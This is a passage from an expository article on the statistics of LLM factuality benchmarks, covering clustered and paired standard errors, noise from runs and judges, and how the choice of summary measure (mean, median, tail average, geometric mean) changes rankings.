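Small benchmarks tend to have the opposite problem. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the standard formulas usually give error bars that are much too narrow when there are fewer than a few hundred questions. In the extreme case, a system with a perfect score on every task has a standard error of zero, even though it might fail the next task. The problem is probably milder for factuality scores, because ratios based on many claims are seldom all identical, but 50 tasks can still easily miss a rare but serious kind of failure.

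The standard error also depends on what the score is meant to measure. In a 2026 report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the US standards institute NIST distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on all similar questions. The choice of questions adds uncertainty only to generalized accuracy, so the difference between two models can be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy. Most readers want to know how models perform on tasks beyond the benchmark.

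### Noise from a small number of claims

Part of the spread in per-task scores is chance, because each score is based on a limited number of claims. Let $\theta_t$ be the share of claims that the system would get right on task $t$ over many attempts. If each report has $n$ claims and errors are independent,

$$\mathrm{Var}(F_t) = \mathrm{Var}(\theta_t) + \text{average of } \frac{\theta_t(1-\theta_t)}{n}$$

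The first term reflects real differences between tasks, and the second is noise. With 30 claims per report and a true rate of 0.80 on every task, the noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.16/30}$, or about 0.07, so scores of 0.70 and 0.90 would not be unusual. With five claims per report, the standard deviation would be about 0.18.

If the observed standard deviation is 0.20 with 30 claims per report, real differences have a standard deviation of 0.19 and account for nearly all of the spread. If the observed standard deviation is 0.10, about half of the variance is noise. The standard error doesn't need to be corrected for this noise, because the observed scores already include it.

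Two groups of questions can have the same average score but differ in how much their difficulty varies and how much a model's answers to the same question vary. In an example from NIST, a set of language models averaged about 83% on each of two groups of questions. The models answered each question about a table of penguins fairly consistently, but some of these questions were much harder than others. On questions about logical fallacies, difficulty varied less and answers to the same question varied more. Asking each question several times would therefore reduce the average's uncertainty more for the fallacy questions than for the penguin questions.

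### Claims from the same report

Errors in a report are rarely independent. An outdated source can supply several wrong figures, and one wrong input makes every number calculated from it wrong, as in the cash-flow answer from the Office Comprehension Benchmark. A judge that is wrong about the topic may also mislabel several claims in the same way.

The *intraclass correlation* $\rho$ measures how alike the claims in a report are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than claims from different reports, and 1 if the claims in each report are either all right or all wrong. Real differences in difficulty between tasks also raise it. Suppose a report has $k$ claims, each with variance $v$. The variance of their mean combines $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances of $\rho v$:

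$$\frac{kv + k(k-1)\rho v}{k^2} = \frac{v}{k}\,[1 + (k-1)\rho]$$

The factor in brackets is the *design effect*, a term from survey statistics. With 30 claims per report and $\rho$ = 0.1, it is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9. A benchmark with 100 such reports has 3,000 claims, but they provide only as much information about the average as about 770 independent claims (3,000/3.9). In the earlier example with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.20, 30 claims per report would imply a $\rho$ of about 0.22, and the 3,000 claims would be equivalent to only 400 independent ones.

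Checking more claims per report therefore helps less and less. At $\rho$ = 0.1, a single report can never provide more information than 1/0.1 = 10 independent claims.

| Reports | Claims per report | Claims checked | Equivalent independent claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 526 |
| 100 | 30 | 3,000 | 769 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 917 |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 1,579 |

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested the formula on a similar case, in which problems share a source. GSM-Symbolic contains many variants of the same school mathematics problems, and $\rho$ for variants of one template was about 0.74. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, 95% intervals that treated the problems as independent contained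 the true score only 51% of the time. For programming tasks from the same code repository, $\rho$ was only about 0.04.

The textbook formula underestimated the increase in GSM-Symbolic's standard deviation by 13% to 21%, mainly because the draws used up much of a small pool of templates. A version that corrected for this was within about 1%. Since $\rho$ varied so much between the two benchmarks, the value of 0.1 for research reports is only illustrative.

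### Clustered standard errors

Instead of assuming a value for $\rho$, one can calculate a *clustered* standard error from the data. Miller recommends this whenever questions come in related groups. If $s_{i,c}$ is the score of item $i$ in group $c$, and $\bar s$ is the mean of all $n$ items, then

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} (s_{i,c} - \bar s)(s_{j,c} - \bar s)}$$

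The sum is large when items in the same group tend to be above or below average together. Miller compares the two standard errors on three benchmarks. The last column is a rough estimate of $\rho$ based on these results.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions on passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 0.5 |
| MGSM (translated mathematics problems) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 0.3 |
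| RACE-H (questions on passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.1 |

An equal-task average already deals with the clustering of claims. If every report has the same number of claims, the clustered formula reduces to the standard error of the per-task scores, apart from a negligible difference between dividing by $T$ and by $T-1$. A pooled ratio $P$ needs the correction. With $n_t$ claims in task $t$ and $N$ claims in total, its standard error is

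$$SE_P = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_t n_t^2 (F_t - P)^2}$$

DeepResearchEval scored Claude 1.8 points above Perplexity, based on roughly 6,000 claims each. If the claims were independent, the standard error of the gap would be 0.9 points, and the gap would be barely significant at the 5% level. If the correlation $\rho$ between claims within a task is 0.1, the standard error is about 2.4 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

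Tasks can also share a source. The 120 analytical questions in the Office Comprehension Benchmark cover only 64 files, and DeepResearchEval's 100 tasks come from at most 50 invented people. A careful analysis would group the scores by file or person.

Clustered methods need a reasonable number of groups. Qiu also tried a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, in this case whole templates or repositories. With ten templates, its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. With a single repository they never did, because one group doesn't show how groups differ. Qiu got better intervals by taking $\rho$ from earlier results on other data.

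### Comparing two systems on the same tasks

When two systems answer the same tasks, they tend to find the same ones hard. A *paired* comparison makes use of this by subtracting one system's score from the other's on each task and computing the standard error of those differences. If both systems have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and their scores have a correlation of $r$, the differences have a variance of

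$$\sigma_d^2 = 2\sigma^2(1-r)$$

In DREAM's combined results, Smolagents scores 3.06 points higher than Tongyi over 231 tasks. Suppose both systems' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.5. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated gives a standard error of 1.9 points and a 95% interval of −0.6 to 6.7, which includes a tie. A paired comparison, which accounts for the correlation, gives a standard error of 1.3 points and an interval of 0.5 to 5.6, so the lead would be statistically significant. On the 50 DeepResearch Bench tasks, Tongyi leads by 0.94 points, which is well within the margin of error under either method.

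The same approach shows how many tasks a benchmark needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about

$$T = \frac{7.85\,\sigma_d^2}{\delta^2}$$

tasks. If $\sigma_d$ is 0.20, a three-point difference takes about 350 tasks. A benchmark with 100 tasks can reliably detect a difference of 5.6 points, and one with 50 tasks a difference of 7.9.

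Miller calculates in an example that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. But with the example's stated correlation of 0.5, the variance should be 1/12, not the 1/9 it uses, which lowers the number to 727.

Producing several answers to each task and averaging their scores can reduce the uncertainty further. Sida Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) compared many pairs of models and found that, after pairing, random variation between answers usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two typical models that solve about half of the problems need to differ by 11 points for an unpaired test to find a significant difference. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

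These methods are easy to apply. The Python library *evalci* (2026) computes clustered and paired error bars for language model evaluations, using statistical routines that are all decades old.

### Running the benchmark again

A second run on the same tasks gives a slightly different score, because the system writes new answers and the judge may label them differently. Shaik and colleagues separated these two sources of noise in the Office Comprehension Benchmark. They collected three responses from each system to every analytical question and had the panel of judges grade each response three times.

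| System | Score | SD between responses | SD between gradings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 59.35% | 0.45 points | 0.15 points | ±1.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.83% | 0.25 points | 0.15 points | ±0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.75% | 0.37 points | 0.18 points | ±0.91 |

New responses changed the scores more than new gradings did, so Shaik and colleagues recommend collecting more responses rather than repeating the grading. They did not count the nine runs as nine separate measurements, because gradings of the same response are not independent. Their intervals use a multiplier of 4.30 instead of 1.96, because three responses give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

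The intervals for GPT-5.5 and Claude do not overlap, which supports GPT-5.5's lead on these 120 questions. However, the intervals do not include the uncertainty from which questions were chosen. If scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of 0.25, for example, the choice of questions alone would add about ±4.5 points of uncertainty to each score, four times GPT-5.5's published interval. A paired comparison of the two models' scores on each question would show whether the lead is likely to hold on other questions.

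Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, found a similar gap after training ten copies of a model that differed only in their random starting values. The copies' scores on COPA had a standard deviation of about 2 points, while the standard error from having only 100 questions was about 4 points.

Repeated runs can also vary more than simple chance predicts. If a system has a fixed probability $p$ of succeeding at a task, the number of successes in $r$ independent runs follows a binomial distribution, with a variance of $rp(1-p)$. A *Beta-Binomial* model lets $p$ itself vary, which raises the variance to

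$$rp(1-p)\left[1 + \frac{r-1}{\kappa+1}\right]$$

where a smaller $\kappa$ means more variation in $p$. The bracket is the design effect again, with $\rho = 1/(\kappa+1)$.

Buran and Čadek (2026), in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, fitted both models to results from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. The Beta-Binomial model fitted much better on both benchmarks. The ranking of the systems hardly changed, but the standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI tools can rediscover known software vulnerabilities, also found a clear advantage for the Beta-Binomial model.

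Both studies predict success from a system's general ability and a task's difficulty. Some of the extra variation may therefore come from systems being unusually good or bad at particular tasks, rather than from changes between runs. In either case, five runs on one task give less information about a system than five independent results.

### Errors by the judge

More tasks and more runs reduce random error but not a judge's systematic errors. Suppose a judge makes the average score 0.05 too high, and the per-task scores have a standard deviation of 0.20. Adding tasks narrows the 95% interval around this inflated average, so the interval contains the true average about 76% of the time with 25 tasks, 29% with 100, and almost never with 1,000.

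An average can be stable across repeated runs with one judge and still change a lot with another. Wang and colleagues ran their quality ratings, which are out of 10, three times with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, and no system's average had a standard deviation above 0.08. But when GPT-5 graded the same reports, the average for Google's own system fell from 8.51 to 5.29, and every other system's score dropped by more than two points. The ranking barely changed, so the judges differed mostly in how high they scored the reports overall.

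The size of the error can differ from task to task even if the judge applies the same standard throughout. Let $a$ be the share of supported claims that the judge passes, and $b$ the share of unsupported claims that it passes by mistake. If a share $\theta$ of a report's claims is truly supported, the expected score is

$$a\theta + b(1-\theta)$$

The figures in *DeepFact* allow estimates of $a$ and $b$ for several automatic checkers. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 61% of the test claims were supported. The table shows the results for a traditional pipeline (SAFE), a general research agent (GPT-Researcher) and the paper's own checker. All the numbers in it are derived from the published figures.

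| Checker | Supported claims passed (a) | Unsupported claims passed (b) | Score when 61% are supported | A true 10-point gap appears as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 41% | 20% | 33% | 2 points |
| GPT-Researcher | 99% | 78% | 91% | 2 points |
| DeepFact-Eval | 88% | 23% | 63% | 6 to 7 points |

The same claims would score 33% with one checker and 91% with another. DeepFact-Eval comes close to the truth here because its two kinds of error nearly cancel, but they would not cancel on every task. It would score a report with 90% of its claims supported too low, at about 82%, and one with 30% supported too high, at about 43%. If $a$ and $b$ also vary by subject, for instance because evidence is harder to find in some fields, the errors could reverse the order of two systems with different strengths.

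Someone who knows both rates can undo the bias by computing $(F-b)/(a-b)$ from the observed score $F$. For the two weaker checkers, $a-b$ is about 0.2, so the correction would multiply the standard error by about five. It would also need separate rates for each kind of task on which the judge behaves differently.

Estimating those rates requires correct labels, which are hard to get. Four experts labelled 80 statements for Wang and colleagues, and the automatic checker agreed with them on 73%, with a margin of about ten points either way because the sample was so small. An expert then re-examined 20 of the disagreements with help from GPT-5.2 and sided with the checker in 70% of them. The checker may therefore be considerably better than the 73% suggests. However, GPT-5.2 could have biased the expert towards the checker's verdicts, and the re-examination did not cover statements on which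 the checker and the experts agreed but might both have been wrong.

*DeepFact* tested PhD-level specialists by hiding claims with known answers among the claims they checked from reports in their own fields. The specialists got only 60.8% of these test claims right. About four in five of the test claims were unsupported, so answering "unsupported" every time would have scored about 80%. The specialists must have accepted roughly a quarter or more of the unsupported test claims.

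The specialists did much better when they reviewed verdicts and evidence from AI checkers. After three rounds with increasingly strong checkers, they reached 90.9%. Part of that gain may come from seeing the same claims again. Still, a benchmark that compares its judge with one round of unaided expert labels risks counting the experts' mistakes as the judge's.

Using several judges reduces the effect of errors that differ between them. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, examined three judges' ratings of 141 chatbot answers in a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the benchmark average, and differences in how judges rated particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. In this and a second application, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included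 this variation. Using three judges and three versions of the prompt instead of one of each would cut the standard error by about half, at nine times the cost.

Using several judges does not remove the errors they share. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, a task much like deciding whether evidence supports a claim. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. If we treat judges like claims in a report, the design effect is 1 + 8 × 0.39, or about 4.1, so nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. On the main dataset, their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. The predicted figure for a majority vote of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates was 94%.

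Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagree, and treated the majority view of 100 annotators as the right answer. Some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings, so judges might overlap less on clear factual claims. But all nine models differed from the human majority on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, and no way of counting their votes could have recovered the majority's answer on those pairs.

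## Choosing a summary: the mean and its alternatives

Even a benchmark with flawless judges has to summarize its task scores in a form readers can act on. The usual summary is the mean, but it is 0.80 for both systems from the first section, even though A scores 0.80 on each of ten tasks while B scores 1.00 on eight and 0 on two. Some other summaries rank A higher, and some rank B higher. The right choice depends on how errors harm the people who use the answers.

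### The case for the mean

The argument for the mean has four premises:

1. The benchmark's tasks are a fair sample of what users ask.
2. A point of score means the same on every task.
3. Harm to the user grows in proportion to the share of false claims in an answer.
4. Whoever chooses a system needs one number.

If all four are true, it is hard to find a better summary than the mean. The total harm to a user over many questions is then proportional to the sum of each answer's share of false claims, regardless of which answers contain the errors, and the mean score predicts that sum.

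The first premise often fails. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, point out that a simple average treats every task as equally important, usually without anyone having decided that it should. In BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, understanding sports counts as much as causal reasoning. This problem comes from the choice of tasks, so a median or a minimum over the same tasks would be just as unrepresentative. Someone who knows what users ask can keep the mean and correct it by weighting each task by demand.

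The second premise is a serious problem for many AI benchmarks, because their scores have no natural unit. Suppose a mathematics test has 300 problems, and 60 of them can be solved with a single technique. A model that learns it gains 20 percentage points, as much as a model that learns to solve 60 unrelated problems. The score can still show roughly which model is ahead, but an average also depends on how far ahead it is. The problem is worse when a benchmark averages different kinds of measurement, as Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) note in *Vote'n'Rank* about GLUE, a well-known set of language tasks.

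Factuality scores are better suited to averaging because they are based on counts of claims. A rise from 0.40 to 0.50 and a rise from 0.80 to 0.90 both mean three fewer false claims in a report of 30. Claims are still an imperfect unit, because some matter more than others and, in an answer with only five claims, each one changes the score by 0.20.

The third premise is the one that makes A and B equally good. Let $u(F)$ be the value to a user of an answer with score $F$. Over $T$ tasks, the average value is

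$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t u(F_t)$$

If $u$ is a straight line, $u(F) = a + bF$, this equals $a + b\bar F$, and the mean score is all the user needs. Now suppose that harm grows with the square of the share of false claims, perhaps because a report's conclusion survives a few errors but not many. The average harm is then

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (1-F_t)^2 = (1-\bar F)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(F)$$

For A this is 0.04, and for B it is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, five times as much. Other users would prefer B. If one known error forces an editor to recheck the whole report, further errors add little work, so B is better because eight of its reports need no corrections.

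In general, A is at least as good as B for every user to whom each additional false claim does more harm than the last, and B is at least as good as A if each does less. This follows from Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of curved functions.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, argue more broadly that no ranking can satisfy everyone. They treat people who use language models as consumers with different utility functions, and assume only that more accuracy never makes anyone worse off. Their examples mostly concern costs, as when one person may prefer a large model with 95% accuracy and another a smaller, cheaper model with 90%.

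A defender of the mean can answer that this objection applies to averaging raw scores, and that users who know their own $u$ can average $u(F)$ instead. That answer works for one user, but readers of a public leaderboard have different $u$, and a linear $u$ is a compromise between those who would choose A and those who would choose B.

On the fourth premise, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest that leaderboards publish several measures and let users set the weights, so that each user gets a personal ranking. Someone choosing between two systems must still put one first, but different people can use different rankings. But Smith (1988), discussing supercomputers in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, argues that people will compare machines by single numbers whatever experts advise, so the number should be a good one. This is a reason to choose the headline figure carefully,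 but leaderboards can still publish other measures alongside it.

### Median and interquartile mean

The *median* is the middle score after sorting, or the mean of the two middle scores when the number of tasks is even. It is 0.80 for A and 1.00 for B.

The *interquartile mean* averages the middle half of the scores. With the scores sorted as $F_{(1)} \le F_{(2)} \le \dots \le F_{(T)}$ and $g$ tasks dropped from each end, it is

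$$\mathrm{IQM} = \frac{1}{T-2g}\sum_{i=g+1}^{T-g} F_{(i)}$$

A quarter of ten tasks is 2.5, which rounds down to $g = 2$. This removes both of B's zeros and two of its perfect scores, so B gets 1.00, while A gets 0.80.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend the interquartile mean for research on programs that learn by trial and error, which researchers often test on video games. Usually a score of 0 represents random play, 1 represents an average human, and there is no upper limit. Two algorithms scored above 50 on *James Bond*. In a comparison over 55 games, one score of 50 adds about 0.9 to the mean, nearly as much as human-level play on every game would.

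The median avoids that problem but is noisy. Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 games and concluded that a reliable median requires roughly 50 to 100 runs, though most papers had used three or five. The interquartile mean gave much narrower confidence intervals than the median.

The main reason for preferring the interquartile mean does not apply to factuality, because per-task scores cannot exceed 1 and one task out of 50 can therefore move the mean by at most 0.02. Extreme scores are usually low, and they are often the ones a user most needs to know about. The interquartile mean is the same whether the worst quarter of the reports have a few extra errors each or consist entirely of inventions. Almost half of the reports could be inventions without changing the median, and Agarwal and colleagues criticize the median for this.

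Both measures suit a reader who wants to know what a typical answer is like and has some other protection against bad ones. If some zeros come from faults in the test, such as a search tool that stopped responding, it is better to rerun the affected tasks than to trim the scores, because trimming also removes genuine failures.

### Tail average and worst-group score

The *tail average* does the opposite of trimming and keeps only the worst scores. For the worst fraction $q$ of the tasks, with $k = qT$,

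$$\mathrm{Tail}_q = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} F_{(i)}$$

For the worst fifth of tasks, the tail average is 0.80 for A and 0 for B. A smaller $q$ makes the measure more cautious. For the worst half of B's tasks, the tail average is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.60, and at $q = 1$ it equals the mean. Banks apply the same calculation to their largest losses and call it expected shortfall. The tail average suits a user who can tolerate ordinary mistakes but not a disastrous answer.

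A tail average is much less certain than the mean because it uses few tasks. The worst tenth of a 50-task benchmark is only five. Chance also lowers it. If a system has an 80% chance of getting each claim right on every task, with independent errors, the worst tenth of its 30-claim reports will average about 0.67. A tail average that low therefore suggests a weakness on particular tasks only if the scores vary more than chance would explain.

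The *worst-group score* is the lowest average among groups of tasks, such as subjects. If $\bar F_j$ is the average in group $j$, it is

$$\min_j \bar F_j$$

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend reporting performance on the worst-off group, an idea they take from the philosopher John Rawls. They expect this to give developers a reason to improve their worst results. Burnell and colleagues describe a program that classified faces as male or female and was right 90% of the time overall, but misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and only 0.8% of men with lighter skin. Reporting the worst-off group would have given a score of at most 65.5% instead of 90%.

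A's worst-group score is 0.80 however the tasks are grouped. B's depends on whether its two failures fall in the same group. If the ten tasks cover five subjects with two tasks each, B gets 0 when both failures are in the same subject and 0.50 when they are in different ones. The measure suits an organization that must serve every group acceptably. It may matter less to someone who asks about only one subject and can look up that subject's score.

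The lowest of several noisy averages is also biased downward, and more so when there are many small groups. Suppose a system is equally good in every subject, with a true average of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.20 between tasks. Its worst subject will score about 0.75 on average if there are five subjects of 20 tasks each, but about 0.60 if there are 25 subjects of four tasks each. Worst-group scores from benchmarks with different numbers of groups are therefore not comparable.

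### Threshold rates and targets

Some users accept or reject an answer as a whole. For them the natural summary is the *threshold rate*, the share of tasks that score at least $c$:

$$R_c = \frac{\text{number of tasks with } F_t \ge c}{T}$$

A passes every task at a threshold of 0.75 but none at 0.90, while B passes 80% of tasks at both, so A is better at the lower threshold and B is better at the higher one.

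A small change in the threshold can change the rate abruptly. A's rate drops from 100% to 0 as the threshold moves from 0.80 to 0.81, although nobody would notice the difference between a report that scores 0.80 and one that scores 0.81. Publishing the rate at several thresholds is safer, unless the intended use dictates one.

In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI reports the share of answers with any error, which corresponds to a threshold of 1.00. This measure depends heavily on answer length. If 1% of claims are false and errors are independent, 74% of answers with 30 claims contain no error, compared with 37% of answers with 100 claims.

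Agarwal and colleagues recommend a related measure, the *optimality gap*. It is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target $\gamma$, and scores above the target earn no extra credit:

$$\mathrm{Gap}_\gamma = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \max(\gamma - F_t,\, 0)$$

The default target of 1 would add nothing for factuality, because the gap would equal one minus the mean. With a target of 0.90, A's gap is 0.10 and B's is 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.18, so A does better. Unlike a threshold rate, the gap distinguishes a near miss from a complete failure. It suits someone who considers 90% accuracy good enough and anything lower steadily worse.

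### The geometric mean

The *geometric mean* multiplies the scores and takes the $T$-th root:

$$G = \left(F_1 \times F_2 \times \dots \times F_T\right)^{1/T}$$

A's geometric mean is 0.80 and B's is 0, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. This measure fits the view that good answers elsewhere cannot make up for a completely false one. An ordinary mean lets them compensate, and Rofin and colleagues question whether that is appropriate.

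The choice of summary can matter little for the leading systems but more for those ranked lower. Rofin and colleagues re-ranked 30 systems on GLUE and 22 on its harder successor, SuperGLUE. The arithmetic and geometric means put the same seven systems at the top of each list. But over the full lists, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.56 for GLUE and 0.45 for SuperGLUE, where 1 would mean an identical order.

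Computer engineers argued about the geometric mean decades earlier. They often compared processors by dividing each program's running time by its time on a reference machine and averaging the ratios. Fleming and Wallace showed in 1986 that the result can depend on the choice of reference machine. In one of their examples, processor X takes 20 and 40 units of time on two programs, and processor Y takes 10 and 80. Relative to X, Y's times are 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25, so Y looks 25% slower. Relative to Y, X's times are 2 and 0.5, so X looks 25% slower. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases, and Fleming and Wallace recommended it for such ratios.

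Smith objected that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". Running both programs takes 60 units of time on X and 90 on Y, yet the geometric mean rates the two processors as equal. Smith held that the faster computer is the one that finishes the same work in less total time, and that a good summary has to track that total. In a further example, three computers each run two programs of 100 million arithmetic operations.

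| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for program 1 (seconds) | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Time for program 2 (seconds) | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Total time (seconds) | 1,001 | 110 | 40 |
| Arithmetic mean speed (million operations per second) | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean speed | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean speed | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

Computer 1 takes by far the longest to finish the work, but it ranks first by the arithmetic mean of the speeds. Only the harmonic mean is consistent with the total time, because it equals total operations divided by total time.

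Fleming and Wallace's reason for using the geometric mean does not apply to factuality scores, because these already share a scale from 0 to 1 and need no reference system. Under Smith's principle, a benchmark designer should first decide which total the user cares about, then pick the summary that tracks it. For an editor who checks everything a system writes, for example, that summary is the pooled ratio.

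The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) adopted the geometric mean for a different reason. Its Human Development Index combines life expectancy, education and income, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In 2010 the UNDP switched from their arithmetic mean to their geometric mean. Rodríguez, then head of research at the office that produces the index, defended the change in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. Under the old formula, the value of an improvement in health did not depend on how bad health already was, so a country in the middle of an HIV epidemic had no more reason to prioritize health than before the epidemic.

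The geometric mean gives more weight to whatever is low. Its sensitivity to one score is

$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial F_t} = \frac{G}{T F_t}$$

so a small gain on a task that scores 0.10 counts nine times as much as the same gain on a task that scores 0.90. Near zero, the weight becomes enormous. The World Bank economist Martin Ravallion worked out what this meant for the index. As Ravallion (2011) explains in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, an extra year of life expectancy in Zimbabwe, the poorest country, was worth the same as an extra $0.51 of annual income per person. In the richest countries it was worth about $9,000. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's average income by 52 cents and shortened lives by a year would have counted as progress. The valuation was so low because Zimbabwe's income score was close to zero, so a few cents made a large difference to the index.

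Rodríguez replied that the index measures people's capabilities, not the value of their lives, and that a little money adds far more to capabilities in a poor country than in a rich one. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, found the reply inconsistent. Rodríguez called the tradeoffs irrelevant, but the office had abandoned the old formula because of its tradeoffs.

Ravallion (2010), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, proposed another formula rather than a return to the arithmetic mean, arguing that it could limit compensation between the components without such extreme results. According to Zambrano (2017), in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, this formula gives more sensible tradeoffs than the official index but less sensible country rankings.

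The same thing can happen with factuality scores. Suppose a system writes ten reports of 100 claims each, with one correct claim in the worst report and 90 in each of the others. If the worst report improves to two correct claims, its score doubles, and the geometric mean would stay the same even if each of the other nine reports fell to about 83 correct claims. One more correct claim in a nearly worthless report would make up for about 60 new errors in good ones, which is hard to defend.

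Zeros also need special treatment. For a related measure of inequality, UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) add one year to everybody's schooling, because a geometric mean does not allow zeros. A benchmark could similarly add a small constant to every score and subtract it from the result. But B would then get 0.25 with a constant of 0.001, 0.39 with 0.01 and 0.58 with 0.1, so its score would depend largely on an arbitrary choice.

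UNDP's treatment of education suggests a better approach. UNDP takes the arithmetic mean of two schooling measures, because it lets one compensate for the other, and uses the geometric mean only to combine education with health and income. A factuality benchmark could likewise average the tasks within each subject and take the geometric mean across subjects. With two tasks per subject, B would score 0.76 if its two failures were in different subjects, but still 0 if both were in the same subject.

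### The summaries compared

The table also includes system C from the section on spread. Its ten reports of 30 claims each contain 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 12 and 20 errors. The worst-subject row assumes five subjects with two tasks each.

| Summary | A | B | C | Suits someone who |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | bears the same cost for every false claim |
| Median | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.88 | wants to know what a typical answer is like |
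| Interquartile mean | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.86 | wants the same with less noise |
| Tail average, worst fifth | 0.80 | 0 | 0.47 | fears very bad answers |
| Worst-subject score | 0.80 | 0 or 0.50 | 0.47 to 0.65 | must serve every subject |
| Share of tasks at 0.75 or above | 100% | 80% | 70% | rejects reports below 0.75 |
| Share of tasks at 0.90 or above | 0% | 80% | 50% | rejects reports below 0.90 |
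| Optimality gap, target 0.90 (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.12 | needs 0.90 and no more |
| Geometric mean | 0.80 | 0 | 0.77 | thinks good answers can't offset a false one |

The summaries differ in more than how they treat complete failures. For example, C has the lowest pass rate, 0.75, but its geometric mean is close to A's because none of its reports is entirely false.

With this many options, a developer could compute them all and advertise the most flattering. Benchmark designers who offer an alternative to the mean should therefore fix the formula, including any threshold or tail fraction, before anyone sees the results.

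The mean is a reasonable headline figure for a general leaderboard of research reports. A tail average or a few threshold rates beside it would add more than a median would, because the typical report is seldom the main worry.

### Showing the whole distribution

Instead of picking one threshold, a benchmark can plot the threshold rate at every value from 0 to 1. Agarwal and colleagues recommend such plots, called *performance profiles*. If each task has several runs, all of them enter the plot, and shaded bands can show the uncertainty. These are a few points from the curves for the three systems:

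| Share of tasks scoring at least | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| System B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| System C | 100% | 90% | 70% | 50% | 0% |

The area under a profile is the mean, because each task adds $1/T$ to the height of the curve from 0 up to its score $F_t$, and so adds $F_t/T$ to the area. All three curves have an area of 0.80. The median is the score at which the curve crosses 50%, and the optimality gap is the area between the curve and 100%, up to the target.

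If one system's profile is never below another's, the first system is at least as good on every summary in the previous table except the worst-subject score, which also depends on the labels. Anyone whose utility rises with accuracy would then have no reason, on accuracy alone, to prefer the second system, so the choice of summary hardly matters.

Agarwal and colleagues warn that when there are many tasks, one profile rarely lies above another at every threshold. In their comparison of Atari-playing programs, some curves crossed several times. The profiles for A and B cross at 0.80, so users who need at least 0.75 should choose differently from users who need 0.90, and the plot shows this.

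A profile doesn't show which tasks had low scores, so it needs a list of scores by subject beside it, or at least a measure such as the Harmony score of Uzunoğlu and colleagues.

### Publishing the score for each task

Anyone who has the individual scores can compute all of these summaries. Burnell and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish every system's result on every test item, along with the items and any labels that describe them. They also want researchers to design benchmarks that deliberately vary important features, break results down by those features in their papers, and explain how they combined the results.

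In one of their examples, an AI system for breast cancer screening did better overall than six radiologists but missed some cancers that all six had found. The researchers could not easily explain those misses. A hospital that saw only the overall result might replace its radiologists with the system. Seeing the individual cases would give it a reason to use both.

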